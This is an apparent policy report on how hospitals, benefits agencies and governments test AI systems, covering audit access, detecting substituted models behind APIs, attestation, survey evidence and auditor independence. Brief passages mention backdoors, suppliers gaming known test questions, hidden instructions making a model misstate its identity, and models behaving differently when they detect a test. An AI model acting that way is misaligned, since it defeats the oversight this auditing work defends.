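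Even the ground truth was not fully independent of the model. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic had also trained the second model on it. Sepsis-3 requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and the researchers treated an infection as suspected when doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. But doctors were receiving the new model's alerts during the study. An alert that prompted a culture and antibiotics could help the patient meet the definition, and so be counted as correct. An alert that led to early treatment could prevent organ damage, and so be counted as a false alarm. The accuracy figures don't show how often either happened.

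Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital using the model validate it locally. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### What would have happened anyway

Doctors would have recognised many of these sepsis cases without the software, so Wong and colleagues repeated their test using only the scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The new model's performance fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For patients it correctly flagged, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order, depending on the site. This suggests the alerts could help, but the study measured prediction rather than survival. To find out whether alerts save lives, a hospital would need to compare similar patients whose doctors did and didn't receive them.

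The benefits agency also needs a baseline. The system finds 1,200 frauds in 5,000 claims, while opening the same number at random would find about 100. But suppose the old mixture of tip-offs and experience used to find 900. The system then finds 300 more frauds a year than the old method did, and the director has to weigh those 300 against its price. The system also does slightly less harm, because it stops payments to 3,800 honest claimants and the old method would have stopped payments to 4,100.

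Last year's results are a weak baseline because the claims may have changed since then. The agency can test the score better by running both methods at the same time. It would assign new claims at random to two groups, choose which files to open by the score in one group and by the old method in the other, and count the frauds and honest claimants among the opened files in each group.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, give a hypothetical example of why an institution has to start collecting evidence early. Two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94 per cent accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout and recorded when doctors overrode it. The other let doctors use it as they liked and has no comparison group. Only the first can tell whether the model improved on its previous care, and the second cannot collect the missing evidence later.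 Srivastava and Sah conclude that more outcome data will not close such a gap. This goes a little too far, because the first hospital's advantage consists largely of outcome data from patients treated without the model.

### When the findings expire

Even a good test describes only the claims that existed when the agency ran it. Drift is the gradual loss of fit between a model and the cases it handles. The numbers an agency routinely sees can hide drift, and they can also suggest it when there is none.

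Suppose fraud falls by half, to 1,000 claims, while the system still catches 60 per cent of it and wrongly flags the same share of honest claims. Precision drops from 24 to about 14 per cent, although the system is no worse at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones. Suppose instead that criminals invent a scheme that the system misses entirely, and 2,000 of the 98,000 previously honest claims are now fraudulent. If the flagged claims stay the same, precision remains at 24 per cent and the agency's reports would show no change, even though the share of fraud caught falls from 60 to 30 per cent.

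A small random sample of unflagged claims each quarter would give some warning. A sample of 250 would normally contain about two frauds. After the new scheme began, it would contain about seven, too few for a precise estimate but enough to justify a larger check.

Agencies can run models for years without this kind of review. GAO found that some risk scores in the IRS's Dependent Database had not been updated since 2001. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity reported that the IRS used to take a fixed number of cases from one group of returns, although people who file late in the season differ from those who file early. The IRS has since started adjusting the selection as the cases change.

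The supply of ground truth can also shrink. IRS officials said in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that staff cuts would mean fewer audits, and perhaps too little data to train new models or retrain old ones when tax law changes. New audits of individual returns fell by 30 per cent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to CFO Brew, a finance news site. The inspector general had pointed to the results of audits the IRS carries out anyway as one source of data in TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). But if a model learns only from returns that earlier models selected, it gets better at finding familiar errors and learns little about the rest. The random audits are therefore more useful than their small share of the total suggests.

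### Summaries and advice

Suppose the benefits agency also buys a tool that summarises claimants' files for its caseworkers. There is no single correct summary to compare the tool's output with, and two experienced caseworkers would write different ones.

Developers usually test AI tools on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that these scores do little to help an organisation decide whether to use a tool. If a supplier reports that 11 per cent of outputs contain invented facts, the buyer still doesn't know which tasks and users the figure covers. A correct output may take so long to verify that the tool saves no time. A public-service chatbot may give accurate information in a format that some disabled people cannot use. People also phrase their requests differently, and the same request can produce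 different answers, so a scripted test may miss much of what happens in an office.

Schwartz and Waters want to study this variation directly. Through their project, FRAME, they plan to have large panels of people carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and describe how they used the tools, worked around them or gave up on them. The project would then turn these accounts into measures of usefulness and friction that organisations can compare. Its founders are still building it, so the paper is better evidence of the problem than of the solution. For high-stakes subjects the panels would work on substitute tasks, so a benefits agency would still have to test the tool on its own files.

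Better benchmarks may not remove the need for such tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies compete on benchmark scores. Keeping the test questions and their weighting secret brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The paper treats this result as a hypothesis because the companies and users were simulated. Still, it illustrates that a test can be hard to cheat on and measure something the buyer doesn't need.

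The agency can replace the search for a correct summary with two narrower questions that have answers: does the summary state anything that the file contradicts, and does it leave out a fact that would change the decision? Two officials can read a random sample of files in full and answer these questions separately. If they often disagree, the agency needs a clearer standard before it can judge the tool. If they agree, the earlier mathematics applies. Even if they found no serious omission in 300 summaries, the true rate could be as high as 1 per cent, or 1,000 claimants a year if the tool summarised all 100,000 claims.

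The agency should also check how the summaries affect its decisions. It could give randomly chosen caseworkers both the file and the summary, and the others the file alone. Senior staff who don't know which cases involved the tool could then review the decisions, while the agency records how long each one took. The agency should measure time savings in particular. Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace study in which generative AI left employees with more tasks and more fragmented work instead of freeing their time.

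Advice to the public is harder to assess because its value depends on what people do with it. The IRS's voice bots and chatbots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, according to GAO. That figure shows that people used the bots, but not that they got correct answers or filed correct returns afterwards. To find out, the IRS would have to sample conversations, ask tax specialists to check the answers, and compare the later returns of similar taxpayers who did and didn't use the bots. It would also have to decide what each bot is for. More than a quarter of the 126 entries in the IRS's inventory of AI projects omitted the project's intended benefit to the agency.

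## What access does an assessment need, and is the tested system the one in use?

The director can use a random sample of claims to estimate how often the fraud score was right, but not to find out why it fails. The estimate is also a poor guide to next month's claims unless the supplier is still running the same model.

### What each kind of access settles

Black-box access lets testers send inputs to a system and read its outputs, but not see its internals. At the start of 2024, most outside audits of the leading AI models relied on it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is not enough, because nobody can try every possible input and testers have to guess which ones matter. Such tests are unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Testers also can't examine the parts of a system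 separately, so if a chatbot refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without correcting the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries give evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model and are easy to repeat. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Casper and colleagues were largely concerned with unusual failures in models that can do a wide range of tasks. The benefits agency mostly wants an error rate, and a sample of outputs is a good way to estimate one. The agency has more reason to agree with Casper and colleagues if it worries that a fraudster will find the one combination of entries that always gets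 a low score.

For the fraud score, the main kinds of access compare as follows.

| Access | What the agency can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the score is right on the cases tested, and whether similar claimants get different scores | Why it fails, and whether it fails on inputs nobody tried |
| Logs | Which version scored each real claim, when, and from what data | What the system would have done with other data |
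| Documentation | What the supplier designed the model for, and which weaknesses its own tests found | Whether any of this holds for the agency's claimants |
| Training data | Whether the agency's test claims were already in it, and which groups it barely covers | How the finished model treats those groups |
| Weights | How the model calculates a score, and which small changes to a claim would move it most | Which claims were fraudulent |
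| Running and modifying a copy | Whether the results repeat on the agency's own computers, and how they change when engineers alter the model | Whether the supplier's live service runs the same copy |

Casper and colleagues call documentation and training data "outside-the-box" access. They note that this access varies a great deal, and a short summary of a model is much less useful than full records of its training and testing. They also describe ways to give testers deep access without handing over the model. For example, a supplier can let testers run any analysis they like on the supplier's machines but prevent them from copying the weights.

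In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to Dave and colleagues, these cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should withdraw.

### The model tested and the model in use

Suppose the agency approves the summarising tool in January after a good test. The tool sends each file to another company's language model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. By June, the tool may not always be using the model that was tested, even though its summaries are still fluent. The developer may have updated the model without telling anyone, the service may send some requests to a smaller model at busy times, or a company in the chain may be charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one.

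Checking a random sample of live summaries every month avoids part of the problem, because it measures the summaries the agency actually receives. But the overall error rate can hide the use of a worse model for some files. Suppose the approved model omits a decisive fact in 1 per cent of summaries and a cheaper model does so in 6 per cent. If the supplier sends a tenth of the files to the cheaper model, those claimants face six times the risk of an omission, but the overall rate rises only to 1.5 per cent. In a sample of 300 summaries, the agency would expect to find four or five bad ones instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance.

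Changes to the fraud score are easier to notice. If the model always gives the same claim the same score, the agency can store 500 old claims with their scores and resubmit them every month. Any difference means something has changed, provided the supplier can't recognise the old claims and treat them specially.

This method doesn't work with language models, which usually give different answers to the same request. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the variation by making the models always choose the most likely next word. They sent 100 queries to commercial services and to copies of the same models on their own machines, and the two sets of outputs never matched exactly. A detection method therefore has to look for patterns across many answers.

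### Detecting substitution from outside

Cai and colleagues tested several such methods on quantisation, which saves money by storing a model's weights less precisely. They trained classifiers to tell the text of quantised models from that of the originals, but accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Similar classifiers had reached about 98 per cent at telling different models apart. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could often make it claim to be something else. Benchmarks didn't help much either. One large model scored 78.2 per cent on a knowledge test before quantisation and 77.8 per cent after.

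Another method, model equality testing, statistically compares many answers given to the same prompts. In the same study, it worked better on large models than on small ones, but did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version. A dishonest supplier can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Cruder substitutions are easier to find. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three of them, with eight models each. Their main method, fingerprinting, sends a model specially designed questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations of reseller and model failed. One model sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B,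 a small open model. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent through them, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own service.

The researchers tested their methods on services they had set up with known models. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged honest services 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, while model equality testing missed about 19 per cent. The findings about resellers cover three services that the researchers chose partly for their popularity, and are weak evidence about official suppliers. But they are a good reason for an agency to ask where its own supplier gets its model.

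A supplier that replaces only some of the answers is harder to catch. The company TokenRhythm Technologies developed a method for this, described in *API-TAIL* (2026). The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model and proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor collects a batch of responses and calculates how surprising each one would be if the advertised model had written it. The score is *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) ÷ √Σ*σ*², summed over the response's tokens (words or parts of words). Here *s* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a token, *H* is the value of *s* the model would expect at that point, and *σ*² is its variance. A typical response from the real model scores near zero.
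2. Honest suppliers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore adjusts the model's temperature, which controls how often it departs from its likeliest words, until the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero.
3. The auditor counts the responses that still score above 3. If there are more than the real model produces under a range of legitimate settings, the service fails.

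With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged apparently honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. The company then simulated suppliers that replaced a tenth of the answers, and the method caught them at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, it never caught the substitute, an older version of the same model served from its developer's own platform with default settings, even with 400 requests. It caught the same older version from another provider 69 per cent of the time, so success can depend on how a company runs a model as well as on which model it is. The method can't check a closed model unless the auditor has its weights.

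An agency may not need to identify the new model if it can detect that something has changed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt, "x", to 189 services every hour for more than four months. From each response they recorded only the log probabilities, which measure how likely various tokens were to come first. These fluctuate a little, so the researchers compared each set of 24 readings with the next 24 and counted only unusually large differences.

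Researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. When they asked some of the providers what had happened, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. At one model's prices, a year of hourly checks with their method would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

Without the providers' confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real changes to a model. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it needs log probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the working services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need them, and tests it on 131 services. It searches for prompts whose answers shift sharply after even a tiny change to the model. An alarm from either method is a reason for an agency to repeat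 its own test, since a changed model may be worse, better or much the same.

### Proof without disclosure

A supplier could also prove which model it ran by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the supplier to one set of weights. It then sends each output with a proof that the committed model produced that output. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains that anyone can check the proof against the commitment without learning anything about the weights.

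Such proofs are slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters. It also cites an estimate that another system would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a protocol that works in milliseconds. The protocol checks values along a path through the network, but the supplier has to reveal the weights on that path.

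*NanoZK* (2026) aims for proofs that take minutes and recommends them for high-stakes decisions and random checks. Random checks would suit the benefits agency, which could demand proofs for a few summaries a day, chosen so that the supplier could not predict which ones. The supplier would still see the claimants' files.

A trusted execution environment is usually faster. This is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and model loaded into it and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. The agency can compare this fingerprint with that of the version it tested. When Cai and colleagues ran a small language model this way on one graphics processor, with 64 simultaneous requests, it processed about 3 per cent less text per second. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI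 Compute* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that the technology did not yet support several graphics processors working together, which large models need.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used such an environment to connect a test with later use. The supplier loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads an encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets. The environment runs the test and publishes the signed result. When someone later uses the model, each answer comes with a signature that links it to the tested version and that version's test result.

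Their prototype used a compressed model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents for the uncompressed model on an unprotected graphics processor. They expect suitable graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times the normal cost. Users must also trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack these environments.

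Even perfect proof of identity says nothing about quality. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a signed record for agencies that use AI to help score research proposals. It would show which model and scoring rules the agency used, and that nobody had altered the proposal or the result. An applicant's appeal could rely on that. But Bicakci stresses that the record can't show that the score was fair or correct. (Nor does a fingerprint rule out that a model behaves differently when it detects a test.)

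### What the contract has to settle

Most of these methods need the supplier's cooperation. Outside auditors usually have to work through a fixed interface with no control over settings or logs, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out. A public body can negotiate for more access, but it has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

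The US Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, directs federal agencies to settle in their AI contracts who owns data and intellectual property, and to guard against depending on one vendor. The EU's voluntary model clauses for public bodies buying AI cover documentation, logging and audits. An agency still has to turn these general terms into specific ones for its own system.

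The benefits agency should own its logs, or at least receive a full copy in a format it can use without the supplier. Each entry should include the input, the output, the time and the exact version of the system. Without the version, the agency can't tell whether a run of bad summaries in May came from a new model or from harder cases.

The contract also has to define what counts as a change. If the definition covers only new models, the supplier can quantise the old one, rewrite its hidden instructions or add a filter without telling the agency. The agency needs notice of all these changes early enough to repeat its tests. A supplier that buys its model from another company can promise this notice only if that company has promised the same to the supplier.

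A frozen version keeps the January test relevant for longer, but it may miss security fixes, and claims will change while the model stays the same. A sensible compromise is to give the institution the right to refuse an update until the old and new versions have run side by side on live files. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study did something similar when they kept Epic's first sepsis model running silently alongside the second.

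Finally, the agency needs permission to test the live service, with enough queries for its samples and with log probabilities where the model can provide them. Without this permission, suppliers can make monitoring harder, even unintentionally. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had started requiring at least 16 output tokens for some models accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out their one-token checks there. The agency should also be free to publish its results. If a contract forbids this, every other agency that buys the same tool has to discover its faults for itself.

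## Do institutions have the staff and independence to assess, and how many do it?

A contract that allows the benefits agency to test its software does little good if nobody there can run the tests. If an investigator needs four hours per file, checking 1,000 random claims takes 4,000 hours, or the working year of two or three people. The agency also needs someone who can draw the sample and calculate the margin of error, and all these staff must be free to report that the score is bad. Counts of how many institutions do this are rare, and the most detailed cover American hospitals.

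### Hospitals that test their own models

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals every year about their information technology. Since 2023 it has asked what share of their predictive models they have evaluated with "data from your hospital or health system". Hospitals answer separately for accuracy and for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for patients of one race.

In a January 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed answers that 2,425 hospitals gave in 2023. Sixty-five per cent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61 per cent had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

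These figures depend on what counts as evaluation. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal data brief, reports from the same survey that 80 per cent of hospitals with predictive models had tested at least a few of them for accuracy, but only 63 per cent had tested all or most. Nong's 61 per cent is evidently close to the stricter count. In 2024 the survey added a question about monitoring models after they go into use, and 1,587 hospitals with predictive models answered as follows.

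| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Tested all or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| *All or most, by type of hospital:* | | | |
| Member of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
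| Customer of the largest records supplier | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another supplier | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Testing became more common overall between the two years, but not in independent hospitals. The share that tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 66 to 76 per cent among members of hospital systems and fell from 44 to 41 per cent among independent hospitals.

The wording of the question may explain part of this gap. A hospital that belongs to a chain can truthfully answer yes if head office tested the model on patients in another city, but Wong and colleagues' sepsis study showed that a setting that suits one hospital may not suit another. For-profit hospitals also reported checking for accuracy and bias at identical rates, 85 per cent in 2023 and 83 per cent in 2024. The matching rates suggest that a few head offices answered for many hospitals, because such matches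 would be unlikely if each hospital had checked for itself.

In 2024, 15 per cent of survey respondents said they didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21 per cent didn't know whether it had tested them for bias. If these percentages have the same base as the rest, only about 3 to 5 per cent of hospitals said they tested nothing. The respondent is usually the chief information officer, but only 41 per cent of hospitals held their IT staff accountable for evaluating models, while 66 per cent held a dedicated committee accountable, so some respondents were describing other people's work. A separate analysis of the same surveys, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 16.8 per cent in 2024.

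About half of the hospitals didn't respond to the survey, and these were more often small, rural and independent. Both analyses give more weight to the small and rural hospitals that did respond, but this can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If hospitals that don't assess their models are also less likely to answer surveys, the true rates are lower than the reported ones.

### Does money buy good assessment?

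Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had built some themselves, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system. They attributed the first link to expertise, because people who can build a model can also test one. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports Nong's worry that poorer hospitals buy off-the-shelf models that suppliers designed for quite different patients, which would mean that the hospitals least able to test their models have the most reason to do so.

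This is plausible, but the survey can't establish that resources cause good assessment. Rich hospitals differ from poor ones in many other ways, including their suppliers and the habits of their head offices. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong's team listed several possible reasons for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it. More money would help with the first two, but it would do little for a hospital that could afford to test and saw no reason to.

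The survey also doesn't measure the quality of assessments. A hospital that compared a sepsis model with the records of 50,000 patients and a hospital that glanced at the supplier's dashboard can both tick "all models". To find out how resources affect quality, researchers would have to give analysts to some hospitals and not to others, then check whether the first group found more of the real faults.

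Market research is consistent with the survey, though it is weaker evidence. Advisory Board (2025) reported that in a Black Book Research poll of 182 hospital leaders in late 2025, 80 per cent had trouble verifying suppliers' claims without formal governance. The median small hospital planned to spend 2.3 per cent of its IT quality and safety budget on governing AI, and the median large system 6.8 per cent. Large systems also have bigger budgets, so the gap in money is much wider than the gap in percentages.

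Meanwhile, hospitals have moved on to generative AI, which is harder to test. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77 per cent of 2,203 hospitals used it in 2025. Counting only tools built into the patient records system, use rose from 32 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in 2025. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85 per cent had tools from outside developers other than their records supplier, and 29 per cent had made or adapted their own. If hospitals that build models are also better able to test them, that 29 per cent is a bad sign. The paper doesn't report whether hospitals had evaluated the tools.

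### What governments know about their own systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) is the closest thing to a census for a national government. Seventy organisations listed 433 AI systems, including experiments and abandoned systems. According to the full Dutch text, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, 120 of these were in use. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, or about 42, the organisation didn't know whether the system met expectations. Some organisations had set no goal to compare results with, and others had a goal but no results.

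The court relied on what the organisations reported, whereas in its earlier audit it had examined nine algorithms itself. It requested a list from each organisation, interviewed 11 of them in depth and left out military and national-security systems (method slides, Algemene Rekenkamer, *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024)). So the other 65 per cent are systems whose owners believe they know how well they work, whether they measured error rates on a random sample or only saw that staff seemed happy.

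Self-reporting probably makes the systems look less risky than they are, too. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities of more than half their systems against the risks, yet they classified most of them as "minimal risk". The court saw an incentive to classify systems this way, since EU law puts heavier duties on high-risk ones. One organisation admitted that it had sorted its systems roughly by how simple they were and said that, once it classified them properly, "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems".

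Eighty-eight per cent of the organisations had no more than three systems, which makes a permanent testing team hard to justify. The Dutch organisations had also abandoned 141 systems, although they said 82 of these had performed as expected or better. One reason was a lack of capacity to develop them further. An organisation without that capacity is unlikely to have people to spare for testing.

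Figures from other governments mostly concern their ability to adopt AI. In a survey by the UK's National Audit Office in autumn 2023, 70 per cent of 87 government bodies said skills were a barrier to using AI. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data roles the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. In the US, GAO reviewed federal agencies' AI inventories in December 2023. Twenty agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five of the lists were complete and accurate. An agency that can't list its systems hasn't tested them all, but none of these figures shows how many systems anyone had tested.

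Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, argue that a ministry can be broadly ready for AI and still lack what a particular system requires. They describe two tools in a large public school system, one that estimates children's body measurements from photographs and one that uses children's reading aloud to spot early learning problems. Developers collected the first data and built an early model of the photograph tool within two months. It then took over six more months to get permission and access to collect data at more schools, and without those schools nobody could tell whether the model worked on a representative group of children. The delay had little to do with anyone's knowledge of machine learning, though two cases can't show how common this is.

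### Why reviewing single cases isn't enough

Many institutions rely on a cheaper safeguard, in which an official reviews each output before acting on it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look legitimate.

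One reason is statistical. Suppose each of the benefits agency's 50 investigators opens 100 flagged claims a year. If 24 per cent of flagged claims are fraudulent, an investigator would expect to find 24 frauds a year, though chance would make the number vary between 16 and 32 in most years. If the score deteriorated until only 18 per cent were fraudulent, she would find about 18, which would look like an ordinary bad year. The agency as a whole would find about 900 frauds instead of 1,200, and anyone who added up the numbers would notice the drop.

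This happened with the first Epic sepsis model. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the model had been in routine use without anyone recognising how badly it performed. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how a model performs across a whole population. They may well suspect that most alerts are false, but they get no alert for the cases the model misses.

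The other reason is that people tend to follow an AI system's advice. In a study published in 2025, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with such advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants. Without AI advice, they picked white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. With severely biased advice, they followed the system's preference up to about 90 per cent of the time.

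Training doesn't seem to stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a small randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors who saw correct advice scored about 85 per cent on a set of diagnostic cases, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent, although they were free to ignore it.

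All three experiments used invented or simplified cases. Participants had less at stake than an official whose name is on the decision, but they probably had more time per case. Legara and colleagues warn that review "becomes nominal" when an institution has too few qualified reviewers. A caseworker with 40 files to clear by Friday, for example, may have little time to review each one.

Reviewers can still catch an obvious mistake in one person's file, which may matter more to that person than the system's average performance. Their decisions to override the system are also evidence, if somebody collects them and checks who was right. Green proposes moving the burden from individual reviewers to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice publicly and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works.

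### Can an institution buy an assessment?

An agency with three AI systems and no statistician could hire one for a month. This may be the only realistic option for small institutions. It provides the necessary skill, but independence is harder to secure because the auditor's income may depend on the people it judges. *Algorithms under scrunity*, an essay from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, cites the AI Now Institute's finding that companies typically commission and control their own external audits. A supplier that pays for its audit can choose a lenient auditor, limit the questions, provide the data, withhold a bad report and hire a different auditor the next year.

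The best evidence that auditors' independence matters comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private firms to measure their emissions. Under the normal system, auditors reported many readings as just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

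The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them had the most effect. Emissions also have a true value that a second engineer can measure the next day, while repeating the measurement for a fraud score means opening more files. But an agency could copy most of the arrangement by choosing the auditor itself, fixing the fee in advance, adding the cost to the price of the contract and having a second team re-examine 50 of the auditor's files.

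New York City has tried to make audits compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have had a bias audit by an independent auditor within the previous year and to publish a summary. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the company, but the employer or supplier can pay for the audit. The central calculation is an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.7. The law does not require anyone to test whether the people the tool selects are good at the job.

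Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer can conclude that it needs no audit because a recruiter reviews the tool's output, even though that review may catch very little.

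Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them, so few are likely to complain.

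Lawmakers elsewhere are trying to regulate auditors or widen the duty. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. In Illinois, SB 315 deals with mandatory audits. A register would help a small hospital avoid fraudulent auditors, and a mandate would give auditors more work. Neither by itself would stop the audited company from choosing and paying its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

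The HIIG essay recommends independent observatories to monitor AI in the public interest, but concedes that those that depend on government funds may soften their criticism of government. Inside the benefits agency, the analyst who tests the score may report to the manager who bought it. It would be better if the analyst reported to someone who had no part in the purchase, and if the agency decided before the test what result would end the contract.

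### How an institution loses the skill

Even an agency that hires outside auditors needs its own experienced investigators, because the auditors check the fraud score against what those investigators find. But investigators who once found fraud through tip-offs and hunches now open the files the system selects, and new recruits have never worked any other way. Over time they become good at recognising the fraud that the score already finds and get little practice with other kinds.

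This makes the system look better than it is. In the earlier example, the score caught 1,200 frauds and missed 800, so it found 60 per cent of them. Suppose investigators check a large random sample of unflagged claims but, being out of practice, recognise only half the fraud in it. The agency will estimate that the score missed about 400 frauds and found 1,200 out of 1,600, or 75 per cent. The director would see the success rate rising and might let more investigators go as a result.

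Some evidence from medicine suggests that skills do fade in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, and a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. It also covers only a few months and one manual skill, and no comparable study has measured whether the skills of fraud investigators or caseworkers decline as fast.

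Hospitals also become more dependent on AI through their records suppliers. In Richwine and colleagues' survey, hospitals that had AI tools from their records supplier used about 2.5 more kinds of AI than hospitals that didn't, after allowing for size, ownership and other differences. These tools come ready to use inside software that staff already have open, but each one is another system to test, from a company the hospital would find very difficult to leave.

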